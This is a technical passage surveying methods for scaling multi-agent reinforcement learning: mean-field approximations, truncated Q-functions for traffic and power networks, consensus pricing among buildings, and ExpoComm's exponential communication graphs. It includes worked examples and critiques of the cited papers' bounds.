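Here s is the state, a is the joint action, and a_k is the action of neighbour k. They write each action as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all the others. The average of the neighbours' lists is the mean action ā, which gives the fraction of neighbours that chose each action. The second step puts ā in place of every a_k:

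Q_j(s, a) ≈ Q_j(s, a_j, ā)

To justify this step, the paper writes each neighbour's action as ā plus a deviation and expands Q_j around ā. The first-order terms cancel because they are proportional to the deviations, which add up to zero. The method discards the remaining second-order terms.

Suppose attacking is worth 4 points next to a neighbour that also attacks and 1 point next to one that waits. If three of four neighbours attack, the average over pairs is 3.25. Let x be the fraction of neighbours that attack. The line 1 + 3x gives 3.25 at x = 0.75, so replacing the neighbours with their average causes no error. The curve 1 + 3x² also matches both pair values but gives only 2.69 at x = 0.75. The gap of 0.56 is the discarded term, which equals half the curve's second derivative (6/2 = 3) times the variance of the neighbours' choices (0.1875).

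The discarded term is therefore zero if the neighbours all act alike or if Q_j is a straight line in ā. Yang and colleagues argue that the second-order terms of different neighbours tend to cancel. They also prove that each term lies between −2M and 2M, where M limits how quickly the slope of Q_j can change. But this bound does not shrink as neighbours are added, and all four terms are positive on the curve above, so they cannot cancel.

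This is a minor restriction. A neighbour either attacks or waits, so the pair values fix Q_j only at x = 0 and x = 1, and a straight line can always join those two points. The first step is more restrictive, because it assumes that the neighbours' effects add together and that the same formula applies to every neighbour.

The update is ordinary Q-learning with ā as an extra input:

Q_j(s, a_j, ā) ← (1 − α) Q_j(s, a_j, ā) + α [r_j + γ v_j(s′)]

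The term v_j(s′) is the agent's expected value for the next state, averaged over its own policy and its neighbours' likely actions. In a one-step game with α = 0.1, a reward of 2 raises an entry from 0.82 to 0.94.

An agent needs ā to choose its action, but ā depends on what the other agents are choosing at the same moment. The algorithm therefore gives each agent the average from the previous step. Yang and colleagues call this version MF-Q. They also train a policy gradient version, MF-AC, whose critic takes ā as an input.

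### Why interchangeable agents help

A hundred agents with five actions each have 5^100 joint actions, about 8 × 10^69. If the agents are interchangeable, a tally of how many choose each action is enough, as in Karabulut and Braun's example with twelve agents. To count the tallies, imagine the agents in a row with four dividers separating the five groups. There are 104 places in the row, and choosing four of them for the dividers gives

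104 × 103 × 102 × 101 / 24 = 4,598,126

combinations. A neural network can simply take the five fractions as inputs, whatever the number of agents.

In Battle, 63 teammates with 21 actions each have about 2 × 10^83 joint actions but only 8 × 10^18 possible tallies of how many teammates chose each action. That is still too many to visit, so the network has to generalize from similar tallies. The network's input also stays the same length when agents die. Yang and colleagues left MADDPG out of their Battle experiments partly because its centralized critic could not handle a changing number of agents.

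Describing the agents' actions more compactly does not make rewards easier to find. In the all-ones game with a hundred agents, the number of agents choosing one can take only 101 values, but the first success takes just as long as it would without this summary.

### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues first tested a shared-reward game called Gaussian Squeeze. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward depends on the total x:

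x exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²)

With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC learned good choices, while four other methods, including a variant of MADDPG, failed to learn at all.

The success of every method with 100 agents is weak evidence that the methods work, because untrained agents already score close to the maximum. The best total is about 445, and random choices by 100 agents add up to 450 on average. With 500 agents, random choices add up to about 2,250, which earns roughly 10^−34 of a point. Yang and colleagues credit the mean action with reducing the noise from other agents' exploration. Noise reduction cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not help until the team happens on a total that earns a measurable reward.

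The second test was the Ising model, a model of magnetism from physics. Each of 400 agents on a 20 by 20 grid points up or down and earns more when its nearest neighbours point the same way. MF-Q closely reproduced the results of a standard simulation, including the temperature at which the agents stop aligning. The method's main assumption holds here because the reward is an exact sum over pairs of interchangeable neighbours.

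In Battle, with 64 agents per team, each method trained against itself for 2,000 rounds and then fought the others for another 2,000. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, in which agents ignore one another's actions. MF-AC beat its counterpart without the mean action but lost to independent Q-learning. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

### What the average hides

Suppose one of an agent's 99 teammates sees an enemy and attacks. The mean action shows that about 1 per cent of the team attacked, but not which teammate did or where, so the agent cannot tell whether the enemy is to its north or its south. Rare roles are lost in the same way, since the action of a team's only scout changes the average by about a hundredth, however important that action is.

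*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how averaging loses information an agent needs. An agent has four neighbours and chooses up or down. It earns 2 points for matching its left and upper neighbours and loses 2 for matching its right and lower ones. If the left and upper neighbours choose up and the other two choose down, the agent should choose up. If the directions are reversed, it should choose down. The average is the same in both cases, two up and two down.

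If the first situation occurs twice as often as the second, a mean-field learner settles on up. It is then wrong a third of the time and earns 2/3 of a point per round on average, while an agent that could tell the situations apart would earn 2.

### One average for each type

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues address this problem by dividing the other agents into types and giving the Q-function a separate mean action for each type. In the example, one average for each pair of neighbours distinguishes the two situations. They prove that the approximation error is at most Lε/2, where L bounds how quickly the slope of the Q-function can change and ε bounds the average distance between an agent's action and its type's mean. Splitting a mixed group into types removes the part of this distance that comes from differences between the types.

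They state that adding types doesn't risk overfitting and only increases computation. But finer types also split the same experience among many more combinations. The figures below are for 100 agents with five actions each.

| Types | Agents per type | Combinations of tallies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 × 10^6 |
| 2 | 50 | 10^11 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 10 | 10 | 10^30 |
| 100 | 1 | 8 × 10^69 |

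With one agent per type, the method recovers the exact joint Q-function along with the original exponential growth.

In a Battle variant with four teams of 72, the multi-type team won 60 per cent of 1,000 games against teams trained by MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. Each team earned extra reward for killing one particular rival team's agents, so telling the opponents apart was useful. The comparison was not entirely even, because each method always controlled the same team, and the multi-type team earned its extra reward for killing agents trained by MF-AC, the weakest method in training.

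When types are unknown, the algorithm groups agents by their recent actions. The multi-type method still won in a predator-prey game where the researchers rotated the methods between teams, but by a smaller margin. Grouping by behaviour is easy when predators mostly attack and prey mostly run, but a scout that usually moves like everyone else would be harder to identify.

### Giving some neighbours more weight

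Another remedy keeps a single average but weights the neighbours unequally. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, 2020) uses attention to learn the weights. Ren trained six methods three times each in ordinary Battle, where the armies start in separate camps, and also tested them with every agent starting in a random position. The figures are percentages of games won against randomly chosen opponents from the same set of trained teams.

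| Method | Separate camps | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 21 | 23 |
| MF-Q | 36 | 7 |
| Attention-weighted Q-learning | 26 | 69 |
| Actor-critic without an average | 72 | 58 |
| MF-AC | 69 | 46 |
| Attention-weighted actor-critic | 75 | 94 |

With random positions, the plain average made both kinds of learning worse. This is probably because an army's average movement shows roughly where the front is when the army starts in one camp, but means something else or nothing when the armies are mixed together. Even in ordinary Battle, the actor-critic did slightly better without the average. Ren's actor-critic methods also beat all the Q-learning methods, whereas Yang and colleagues found that independent Q-learning beat both of their actor-critic methods. The two papers used the same rewards and team size, so results in Battle seem to depend heavily on implementation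 details.

Ren's weighted methods also average the neighbours' states, which MF-Q does not use. Some of their advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the weights.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose weights by asking how much each neighbour's action matters to the agent's decision. The calculation has three steps:

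1. The agent computes its action probabilities using the ordinary mean action.
2. For each neighbour, it replaces the mean action with that neighbour's action and computes the probabilities again.
3. The neighbour's weight is proportional to the difference between the two sets of probabilities, plus a small constant.

Suppose one neighbour's action produces a score of 1 and the others each produce 0.01. The first neighbour's weight is 0.62 among 63 neighbours and 0.20 among 399. In a plain average, its weight would be 0.016 among 63 and 0.0025 among 399.

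The method transferred well to larger teams. Ma and colleagues trained it with 64 agents per side and used it in larger games without further training. It won nearly every game of 100 against 100 when its opponent was MF-Q trained at that size, and 32 per cent of games at 400 against 400. MF-Q trained with 64 agents did much worse in the larger games. Random weights did worse than the plain average, so the improvement did not come from uneven weighting alone.

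The causal weights still cannot identify an individual, because two neighbours that take the same action always get the same weight, even if one is beside an enemy and the other is far away. The new average makes important actions easier to notice, but it adds no information because it can be computed from the old average and the agent's own view.

### When agents see only some of their neighbours

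The original method assumes that agents can observe what the others just did. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (Yang, Liu and Zhou, 2023) describes an earlier remedy for agents with a limited view. This remedy treats the visible neighbours as a sample of the whole group and draws possible averages from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of fractions.

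Suppose an agent sees six neighbours, four of them attacking, and each neighbour has five possible actions. If the method adds one imaginary neighbour for each action, it estimates the attacking fraction as (4 + 1)/(6 + 5), or 45 per cent, instead of 67 per cent. The estimate allows for actions the agent has not seen, and the imaginary neighbours matter less as the agent sees more real ones.

Yang, Liu and Zhou object that the most common action may be the wrong one to take. In their example, most neighbours move down, while the agent should move up to help encircle the enemy. The objection is weaker than they suggest, because a Q-function can learn that moving up is the best reply to a group moving down. The Q-function fails only when the best reply to the same average differs between situations the agent cannot otherwise tell apart.

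Their own method uses attention to select which visible neighbours to include in the average. In games with 25 agents per side, its rewards rose faster during training than those of MF-Q, MF-AC and the Dirichlet method. They also claim to prove that the average over the selected neighbours stays close to the average over all agents, but their bound has the form of a bound for random samples, and the method chooses neighbours deliberately.

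### Learning from recorded battles

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) avoids trial and error by learning from recordings of agents already trained with mean-field Q-learning. The system is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Each example is a trajectory, which is one agent's sequence of states and actions.

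To plan for N agents, the model starts with about √N noisy trajectories, or about 100 for 10,000 agents. As it removes the noise, it copies and varies them until every agent has one. An average over pairs of trajectories makes each plan depend on the others, and a separate estimate of future reward steers the plans towards better results. Each agent carries out only the first action in its plan before the model plans again.

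In Battle with 1,000 agents, Li and colleagues compared the system with nine other methods on recordings of varying quality. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 100 is the expert's score.

| Recordings | Mean-field Q-learning from recordings | Mean-Field Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained agents | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| Half-trained agents | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| All experience from training | 56.3 | 71.3 |
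| Expert and random play mixed | 50.8 | 67.5 |

Removing the interaction between trajectories lowered the score on recordings of half-trained agents from 75.8 to 53.1. Across Battle, the Ising model and Gaussian Squeeze, the full system had the best score in 10 of 12 comparisons with 1,000 agents and in 11 of 12 with 10,000. The largest Battle runs need a different setup from the one described, because the stated 45 by 45 map has only 2,025 cells.

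Li and colleagues prove that the error from the mean-field approximation scales as H²/√N, where H is the number of steps planned ahead and N is the number of agents. Adding agents reduces the error because a larger population's behaviour fluctuates less around its average. But doubling H requires 16 times as many agents to keep this part of the error the same. The proof assumes that the agents are interchangeable and that rewards and movements change smoothly with the state of the population. These assumptions fit poorly when a single scout's discovery should redirect the whole team.

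The system's success also depends partly on the recordings. Someone must first train agents that play well enough to record, so the system does not show how a team of thousands could discover good behaviour from scratch.

### An average in place of a message

In these methods, the mean action acts as a message with fixed content. Each agent in effect reports what it just did, and the algorithm averages the reports, so no agent learns to decide what to tell the others. CommNet also averages what agents send, but its agents learn what to send. With fixed content, sender and receiver don't have to discover a code together, but the message leaves out anything the agents' actions do not reveal.

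Ren's method comes closest to communication because it passes on what neighbours observe, but even in this method, training determines only the weights. Yang, Liu and Zhou call some of their network's internal vectors "messages", but the network uses them only to select neighbours.

Agents still need to receive the mean action after training. In the current version of Battle, an agent's default view shows other agents' positions and health, but not their latest actions. Real robots would need sensors or a radio link to supply the mean action. The Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* describes another summary, an optional minimap that shows every agent roughly where both teams are concentrated. It preserves some of the location information that the mean action loses, but as with the mean action, the designer decides what information the agents receive.

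Agents could in principle use their actions as signals, for example by attacking an empty cell to warn teammates of an enemy. In Battle, the signaling agent would receive the 0.1-point penalty for attacking, while another agent would get any reward for a resulting kill.

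## Traffic and power networks: modelling only the neighbours

Averaging discards information about which neighbour did what. Another way to shrink the problem is to model each nearby agent separately and leave out the distant ones. This suits agents that affect one another through a network, such as traffic lights joined by roads or buildings joined by power lines.

A city might have a traffic light at every junction of a square grid. Each light detects whether the north–south and east–west queues are long, which gives it four local states, and chooses which direction gets a green light. Each junction therefore has 8 combinations of state and action, and a hundred junctions have 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90. But the cars released by a green light reach the next junction before they reach more distant ones.

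### Influence that travels one hop at a time

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, describe such systems as a graph. Each agent is a node, and a hop is the distance from a node to its neighbour. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent earns its own reward, the team tries to maximize the average of these rewards, and each agent chooses its actions from its own state alone. (Their traffic example treats stretches of road as the agents, but junctions work the same way.)

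Let Q_i be agent i's discounted future reward, given the states and actions of the whole network. The exponential decay property holds if changing everything more than κ hops away from agent i changes Q_i by at most

c ρ^(κ+1)

for every agent, every κ and every set of local policies. The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra hop shrinks the possible effect by the same factor.

Any network of this kind has the property with ρ = γ, the discount factor, and c = r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the largest possible reward. An agent κ + 1 hops away needs κ + 1 steps to affect agent i, so it cannot change agent i's rewards before then. Even if it changed every later reward from 0 to r̄, the discounted total would change by only r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

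### A Q-function with a cut-off

This justifies a truncated Q-function, which takes only the states and actions within κ hops as inputs. Its value is an average of the true Q_i over what the distant agents might be doing, so it is wrong by at most c ρ^(κ+1). Training then repeats three steps:

1. The lights follow their current policies for an episode.
2. Each light updates a table of truncated Q-values, using its own reward and the states and actions in its neighbourhood.
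3. Each light adds up the truncated Q-values of all the lights within κ hops, divides by N, and uses the result in its policy gradient update.

A traffic light's update leaves out rewards from the far side of the city, along with the cross-agent noise they would add. This works only if agents have individual rewards, because a single team score could not be split up this way.

The table has one entry for each combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood, however large the city is. Training has to visit every entry, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries and at most polynomially with N. The figures below are for a junction far from the edge of the grid, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

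| Hops, κ | Junctions included | Table entries | Error bound, general | Error bound, weak interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 5 | 32,768 | 8.1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 13 | 5.5 × 10^11 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 61 | 10^55 | 5.3 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 841 | 3 × 10^759 | 1.1 | 10^−7 |

### How much the guarantee is worth

In the general case, c is 10 and ρ is 0.9, and no Q-value can exceed 10. Guessing 5 every time would therefore never be wrong by more than 5, which is better than the five-hop bound of 5.3. Twenty hops bring the bound down to 1.1 but require an impossibly large table. Only the one-hop table is practical, and its error bound is 8.1. A discount factor of 0.99 would suit traffic better, because jams build up over many steps, but it would raise the twenty-hop bound to 81 out of a possible 100.

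The guarantee becomes useful when influence fades faster than discounting alone requires. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives one condition for this. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a change in one agent's current state can alter the probabilities of another agent's next state. These values are added up over each agent's neighbours, along with the effect of the agent's own state and action. If no agent's sum exceeds some number below 1, the decay factor is that number times γ. The last column of the table uses a sum of 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.45 and makes a one-hop table quite accurate.

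Traffic can easily violate this condition. If each step lasts one second, a long queue will almost certainly still be long at the next step and a short one will still be short, so a junction's effect on itself is already close to 1.

Qu, Wierman and Li have a condition that allows the effects of the city's initial state to fade more slowly. Each junction's dependence on that state must shrink by a factor of μ per step, and the decay factor is then γμ. If the dependence halves every ten steps, μ is 0.93. Taking the other constant in their formula as 1, the bound is 4.4 at five hops and 0.32 at twenty. Slow travel lowers the bound more. If cars need five steps to get from one junction to the next, a junction six hops away cannot have an effect for 30 steps, and the bound at five hops falls to 0.42.

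When the goal is the undiscounted long-run average reward, influence may not decay with distance at all, because such networks can encode NP-hard problems like graph colouring. The decay does hold under the condition on interaction strengths. Qu, Lin and colleagues tested a one-hop version on a wireless network with 25 users, where two users block each other if they transmit to the same access point at the same time.

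The guarantee for the policies is weaker than the one for the Q-values. Training is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is within some margin of zero, and that margin is proportional to ρ^(κ+1). With c = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the neighbourhood must extend 67 hops before the margin is smaller than the largest gradient the problem allows. Even a point with zero gradient may be a poor local optimum. The proof also assumes that training keeps visiting every combination in each neighbourhood, so it does not address the exploration problem that makes the all-ones game so hard. A one-hop method may do much better in practice than these worst-case figures, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

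### Learned messages between neighbours

In both methods, agents share states, actions and Q-values within κ hops during training and exchange nothing afterwards. A traffic light that detects only its own queues cannot prepare for cars the next light has just released. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) introduced NeurComm, a learned channel between direct neighbours. Like DIAL and CommNet, NeurComm passes gradients through the channel.

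*PowerNet* (2020), a system for controlling power grids, shows how such a channel can work. Each agent keeps a hidden vector that summarizes what it has observed and received so far. At every step it sends this vector to its neighbours, uses their vectors and its new observation to update its own, and chooses an action. Because the vector also reflects earlier messages, information can spread from neighbour to neighbour. Information from five junctions away takes five steps to arrive, if the agents in between learn to pass it on.

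Traffic lights that communicate only with their neighbours avoid much of the difficulty of broadcasting to every light. A 10 by 10 grid has 360 directed links between neighbours, compared with 9,900 if every light can reach every other. However large the city, each light hears from at most four others, so it doesn't have to pick out an important message from 98 irrelevant ones. The neighbours still have to learn a code together.

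Chu and colleagues also introduced a spatial discount factor. An agent learns from its own reward plus the rewards of others, and each hop of distance multiplies a reward's weight by a number α between 0 and 1. Suppose every light's choice adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to its own reward, as in the counting game. With a hundred lights and equal weights, the noise from the others has a variance of 99. With α = 0.5, that variance is below 1.8 on a square grid of any size. The drawback is that a light's training gives less weight to jams it causes far away.

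Chu and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated traffic signals and on cruise control, where connected cars adjust their speeds to one another. NeurComm learned faster and controlled the traffic better than the communication protocols available in 2020. A suitable spatial discount also improved the learning of algorithms that did not communicate, because it made credit assignment better.

### Predictions in place of invented codes

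Centralized critics cause the same difficulty in power grids with many small generators as in other large teams. *A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2023), a paper on voltage control, attributes the difficulty to critics that take every generator's observations and actions as input.

In *Efficient and scalable reinforcement learning for large-scale network control*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid such critics and reduce the amount of real experience that agents need. According to a summary by Peking University (2024), each agent learns a model of how its local state changes, uses it to predict future states, and sends the predictions to its neighbours. The agents then practise on these predictions. Errors accumulate in long predictions. For example, a model with a 95 per cent chance of being right at each step has an 86 per cent chance of being right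 throughout three steps, but only a 36 per cent chance throughout twenty. The method therefore uses many short predictions instead of a few long ones. Short predictions also need less communication, because only agents within a few hops can affect an agent's next few steps.

A predicted queue length has a meaning before training starts, so the agents have to learn to predict it but don't have to invent a code. The university reports good performance with little communication on traffic and power networks with hundreds of agents. It explains the traffic results by the fact that conditions across the city affect each junction indirectly, through the roads that lead to it. This helps when a light doesn't need to respond to distant traffic until the cars get close.

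*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the truncated Q-function to continuous states such as room temperatures, where a table can't list every state. The method replaces the table with a weighted sum of features derived from how each neighbourhood changes over time. It did better than generic neural networks in tests on heating control and on synchronizing oscillators. The agents can read nearby agents' states but send no learned messages.

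Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Meets Locality*, shrink the table by finding which variables matter and dropping the rest. A traffic light may need to know about only one of its neighbour's two queues, the one whose cars are heading towards it. In the one-hop example, this would cut the table from 32,768 entries to 2,048. But it also triples the error bound. At five hops the bound is 16, although the values themselves cannot exceed 10. The agents read their neighbours' states directly and adapt to networks with changed conditions. In wireless tests on grids of size 3 to 5, they adapted faster than agents trained by three other methods. These tests used small tables and gave the agents full observations, so they had no hidden information to communicate.

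### A shared price for a thousand buildings

Teams can be much larger when agents do not affect one another's states at all. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson call this separable dynamics in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026). Their agents control buildings with solar panels and batteries. One building's decisions don't change another's demand or battery charge, but the buildings together must keep their average use of the power grid below a limit.

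The method turns the limit into a price. Each building has a number λ, and its training reward is reduced by λ for every unit of energy it takes from the grid. Its policy receives λ as an input and trains with values from 0 to 15, so it learns how to behave at any price in that range. After training, each building adjusts its own λ as follows:

1. It compares its grid use with an equal share of the limit. If the share is 10 units and the building uses 14, λ rises by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. If the building uses less than its share, λ falls, though never below zero.
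2. It moves λ slightly towards the average of its neighbours' values.

Only the second step involves communication. Without this exchange, a building with high demand keeps raising its price even when the district as a whole is below the limit. In a test with seven buildings, the two with double demand raised λ to its cap of 15. The buildings stayed within the limit only by postponing some of their demand indefinitely. With the exchange, the same policies met both the limit and the demand. The limit held in all ten runs of a further test, and energy cost only 0.09 per cent more than with a central controller that set one λ for every building.

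Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained only two policies, one for normal demand and one for double demand, in 27 minutes. They used these policies for every team size up to 1,000 buildings, though they write of thousands in the abstract. Running time grew linearly with team size, and the buildings reached a common λ at every size. However, the researchers compared costs with those of a central controller for only seven buildings.

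The proof also depends on how quickly averaging spreads λ through the network. If the buildings form a ring, the bound on how far apart their prices can be is roughly 10,000 times looser for 1,000 buildings than for ten. More rounds of averaging per step would tighten the bound.

The method handles a thousand agents because the problem splits into a thousand separate ones once the price is known. The joint state space still contains exponentially many states, but each policy needs to consider only one building's part of it. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that congested traffic falls outside their assumptions because one vehicle's actions change another's journey. They also compiled the largest team sizes for the earlier methods in the first three rows below.

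| Method | What agents exchange after training | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Qu, Lin and colleagues | Nothing | 25 agents |
| NeurComm | Learned messages | 28 agents |
| *PowerNet* | Learned messages | 40 agents |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | Predicted states | Hundreds of agents |
| Liang and colleagues | Current states | Grid of size 5 |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | One number, λ | 1,000 agents |

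In all the larger tests, the designers fixed the meaning of what the agents communicate. The tasks differ too much to show that this is why the methods scaled, but none of these results shows hundreds of agents communicating in a learned code.

### Distant agreement and dense networks

Suppose two lights on opposite sides of the city earn a reward only if they turn green at the same step. The model has to treat them as neighbours, however far apart they are, because the reward depends on both. One extra link adds little to the model. But if all N lights must match, as in the all-ones game, every light is a neighbour of every other, and a one-hop table is as large as the full one.

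Agreement across a network can fail even when every reward is local. Suppose each traffic light on a 10 by 10 grid earns a point for every neighbour that makes the same choice. If the left half of the city settles on 0 and the right half on 1, each light along the border still agrees with most of its neighbours and would lose by switching. The team therefore stays in this split, although 170 of the 180 pairs of neighbours agree. The theorem allows zero-gradient points like this one, and a larger κ would not remove it.

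Passing messages from neighbour to neighbour is too slow if distant lights must respond at once. When one light detects an ambulance, a light twenty hops away receives the message twenty steps later. A faster channel would solve that problem but weaken the argument for truncation, which relies on influence travelling about one hop per step. If every agent can receive and react to every other agent's messages within a step, distant agents can affect one another's rewards almost immediately, and discounting no longer makes their influence small.

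Dense networks cause trouble even without such a channel. The table below counts the agents within reach in a network of 1,000.

| Network | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Square grid | 5 | 13 | 25 |
| Random links, 20 per agent | 21 | up to 401 | nearly all |
| Every pair linked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 20 random links per agent, even a one-hop table has 8^21 entries, or about 9 × 10^18. Qu, Wierman and Li acknowledge that their method remains exponential in N on dense graphs and expect to need further assumptions about structure. A neural network can replace the table, but training it then runs into the same shortage of data as training a centralized critic.

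Distant parts of a network can also affect each other strongly. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines almost immediately, and these may overload in turn. *Transformer-Based Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) gives cascading power failures and epidemics as cases that decay-based methods handle poorly. Qu was also the first author of both decay papers. The 2025 paper's alternative uses transformers, neural networks built on attention, which can relate distant agents directly. It assigns credit counterfactually, as COMA does.

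## ExpoComm: a fixed communication graph for a hundred agents

If agents on a 10 by 10 grid send messages only to their neighbours, information takes 18 steps to travel between opposite corners. Broadcasting to everyone takes one step, but it needs 9,900 links, and each agent must interpret 99 incoming messages. *Exponential Topology-Enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called ExpoComm. A fixed rule sets which agents send to which, and the agents learn only what to send and how to use what they receive.

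### The cost of learning the links

Many earlier systems also learn which agents communicate with each other. Li and colleagues argue against this in large teams because useful partners become harder to identify as the number of candidates grows, and because methods that consider every pair of agents need too much memory during training.

CommFormer, introduced in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), uses memory to store a trainable score for every ordered pair of agents. Each agent sends messages to the agents with the highest scores in its row of the score matrix. Training alternates between improving the agents' networks and using separate episodes to improve the scores. Random noise added to the scores lets the agents try different links during training. After training, the graph stays fixed.

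For a hundred agents, the scores are only 10,000 numbers. But CommFormer also gives each pair a vector, which it uses to compute how much attention one agent pays to another. If each vector has 64 numbers of four bytes, one layer needs 0.19 megabytes per time step for 27 agents and 2.6 megabytes for 100. Training has to keep these values for many steps at once to compute gradients, so a batch of 1,000 steps would take 2.6 gigabytes per layer for 100 agents.

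In Hu and colleagues' largest test, a StarCraft battle with 27 units against 30, CommFormer won 96.9 per cent of games using 40 per cent of the links and 100 per cent using all of them. MAPPO, whose agents don't exchange messages, won 93.1 per cent. Using fewer links reduced performance more in larger teams. At 40 per cent, a team of a hundred would still have 4,000 links.

Hu and colleagues also argue against fixing the graph by hand, because win rates varied widely among the fixed graphs they generated at random. ExpoComm's graph is fixed too, but its designers chose it for how quickly it spreads information.

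### Building the graph

In a circle of eight agents numbered 0 to 7, each agent sends to the agents 1, 2 and 4 places ahead. Agent 5, for example, sends to agents 6, 7 and 1. The distances stop at 4 because the next power of two, 8, would bring a message back to its sender. The team has 24 links, compared with 56 if every agent sent to every other agent.

With a hundred agents, the distances are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so each agent sends to seven others and there are 700 links. Doubling the team to 200 adds the distance 128 and brings the total to 1,600 links, while connecting every agent to every other would need 39,800.

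This is the static exponential graph. In the one-peer version, each agent uses one of these distances per step. It sends a message 1 place ahead at the first step and doubles the distance each step until it reaches 64 at the seventh, then starts again. A hundred agents therefore use only 100 links per step.

Li and colleagues give the number of links in the static graph as N⌊log₂(N − 1)⌋, which is 600 for a hundred agents. This formula misses one recipient per agent because the distances start at 2⁰. Their formula for the length of the one-peer cycle has the same error, and following it literally would leave out the longest jump. Ying, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training*, give the correct cycle length, ⌈log₂ N⌉, which is 7 here. They studied these graphs as a way for many computers to train one neural network by averaging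 their copies of its weights.

### How one observation reaches everyone

Suppose agent 0 discovers something at the start of the one-peer cycle. At the first step, it tells agent 1. At the second step, both send it 2 places ahead, so agents 0 to 3 know. At the third step, these four send it 4 places ahead, so agents 0 to 7 know. The number of agents that know keeps doubling until it reaches 64 after six steps, and the seventh step reaches the remaining 36.

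This works because every distance up to 99 is a sum of different powers of two. For example, 77 = 1 + 4 + 8 + 64, so the information reaches agent 77 through agents 1, 5 and 13. Each agent on the route keeps the information until the right jump comes up. The order of the jumps doesn't affect their sum, so seven steps are enough wherever the cycle starts.

The table counts how many of a hundred agents have the information after each step. The first row shows a simple ring for comparison.

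| Graph | Links per step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next agent only | 100 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| One-peer exponential | 100 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 100 |
| Static exponential | 700 | 8 | 30 | 65 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The static graph is two steps faster, but it uses 3,500 transmissions to reach everyone, against 700 for the one-peer version.

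Li and colleagues' proof that information reaches every agent relies on a result by Ying and colleagues, who showed that one full cycle of one-peer averaging gives every agent the team's exact average. They proved this only when N is a power of two, and in their numerical tests it failed for other sizes. With a hundred agents, the seven jumps can be combined in 128 ways, so 28 positions are reached by two routes and 72 by one. An average would count some agents twice. Every agent still receives the information, so Li and colleagues' conclusion holds for a hundred agents even though their proof does not cover that case.

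### Remembering and summarizing

In the one-peer version, a message that needs seven steps to arrive is useless if the agents along the way forget it, so each agent has a recurrent network that keeps a vector of numbers and updates it whenever a message arrives. In the static version, an attention block combines the agent's incoming messages. The agent then chooses its action using its own history and its current message.

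In the infrastructure task described below, each agent observes 30 numbers about its own component, which makes 3,000 for a hundred agents. The networks' hidden vectors hold only 64 numbers, so the agents cannot pass on everything and have to learn a useful summary during training.

The team's reward gives agents little guidance on what to put in their messages, because a message may affect the reward only after several agents have merged it with others, up to seven steps later. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Topology-Aware Pairwise Scoring for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that agents trained this way may settle on sending zeros or noise. To provide more guidance, Li and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, a second training target for the messages themselves. They use one of two kinds, depending on the task.

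The first kind is reconstruction. An extra network predicts the state of the whole environment from a single agent's message, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. In the autoencoder method of Lin and colleagues, a message only had to describe what its sender saw. In ExpoComm, a sender can also reduce the error by passing on what other agents have reported. The extra network is needed only during training.

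The second kind, contrastive learning, doesn't need the global state. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one agent's message and a message that another agent sent at the same step.
2. It draws 20 messages from steps further away in time than the graph's diameter, which is the number of steps information may need to reach everyone.
3. It measures how similar the first message is to each of the other 21, and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
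4. The loss is minus the logarithm of the share that goes to the message from the same step.

If all 21 messages are equally similar to the first, the matching one gets a share of 1/21 and the loss is 3.04. If the matching message's similarity is 0.2 higher than the others', on a scale from −1 to 1, its share rises to 47 per cent and the loss falls to 0.76.

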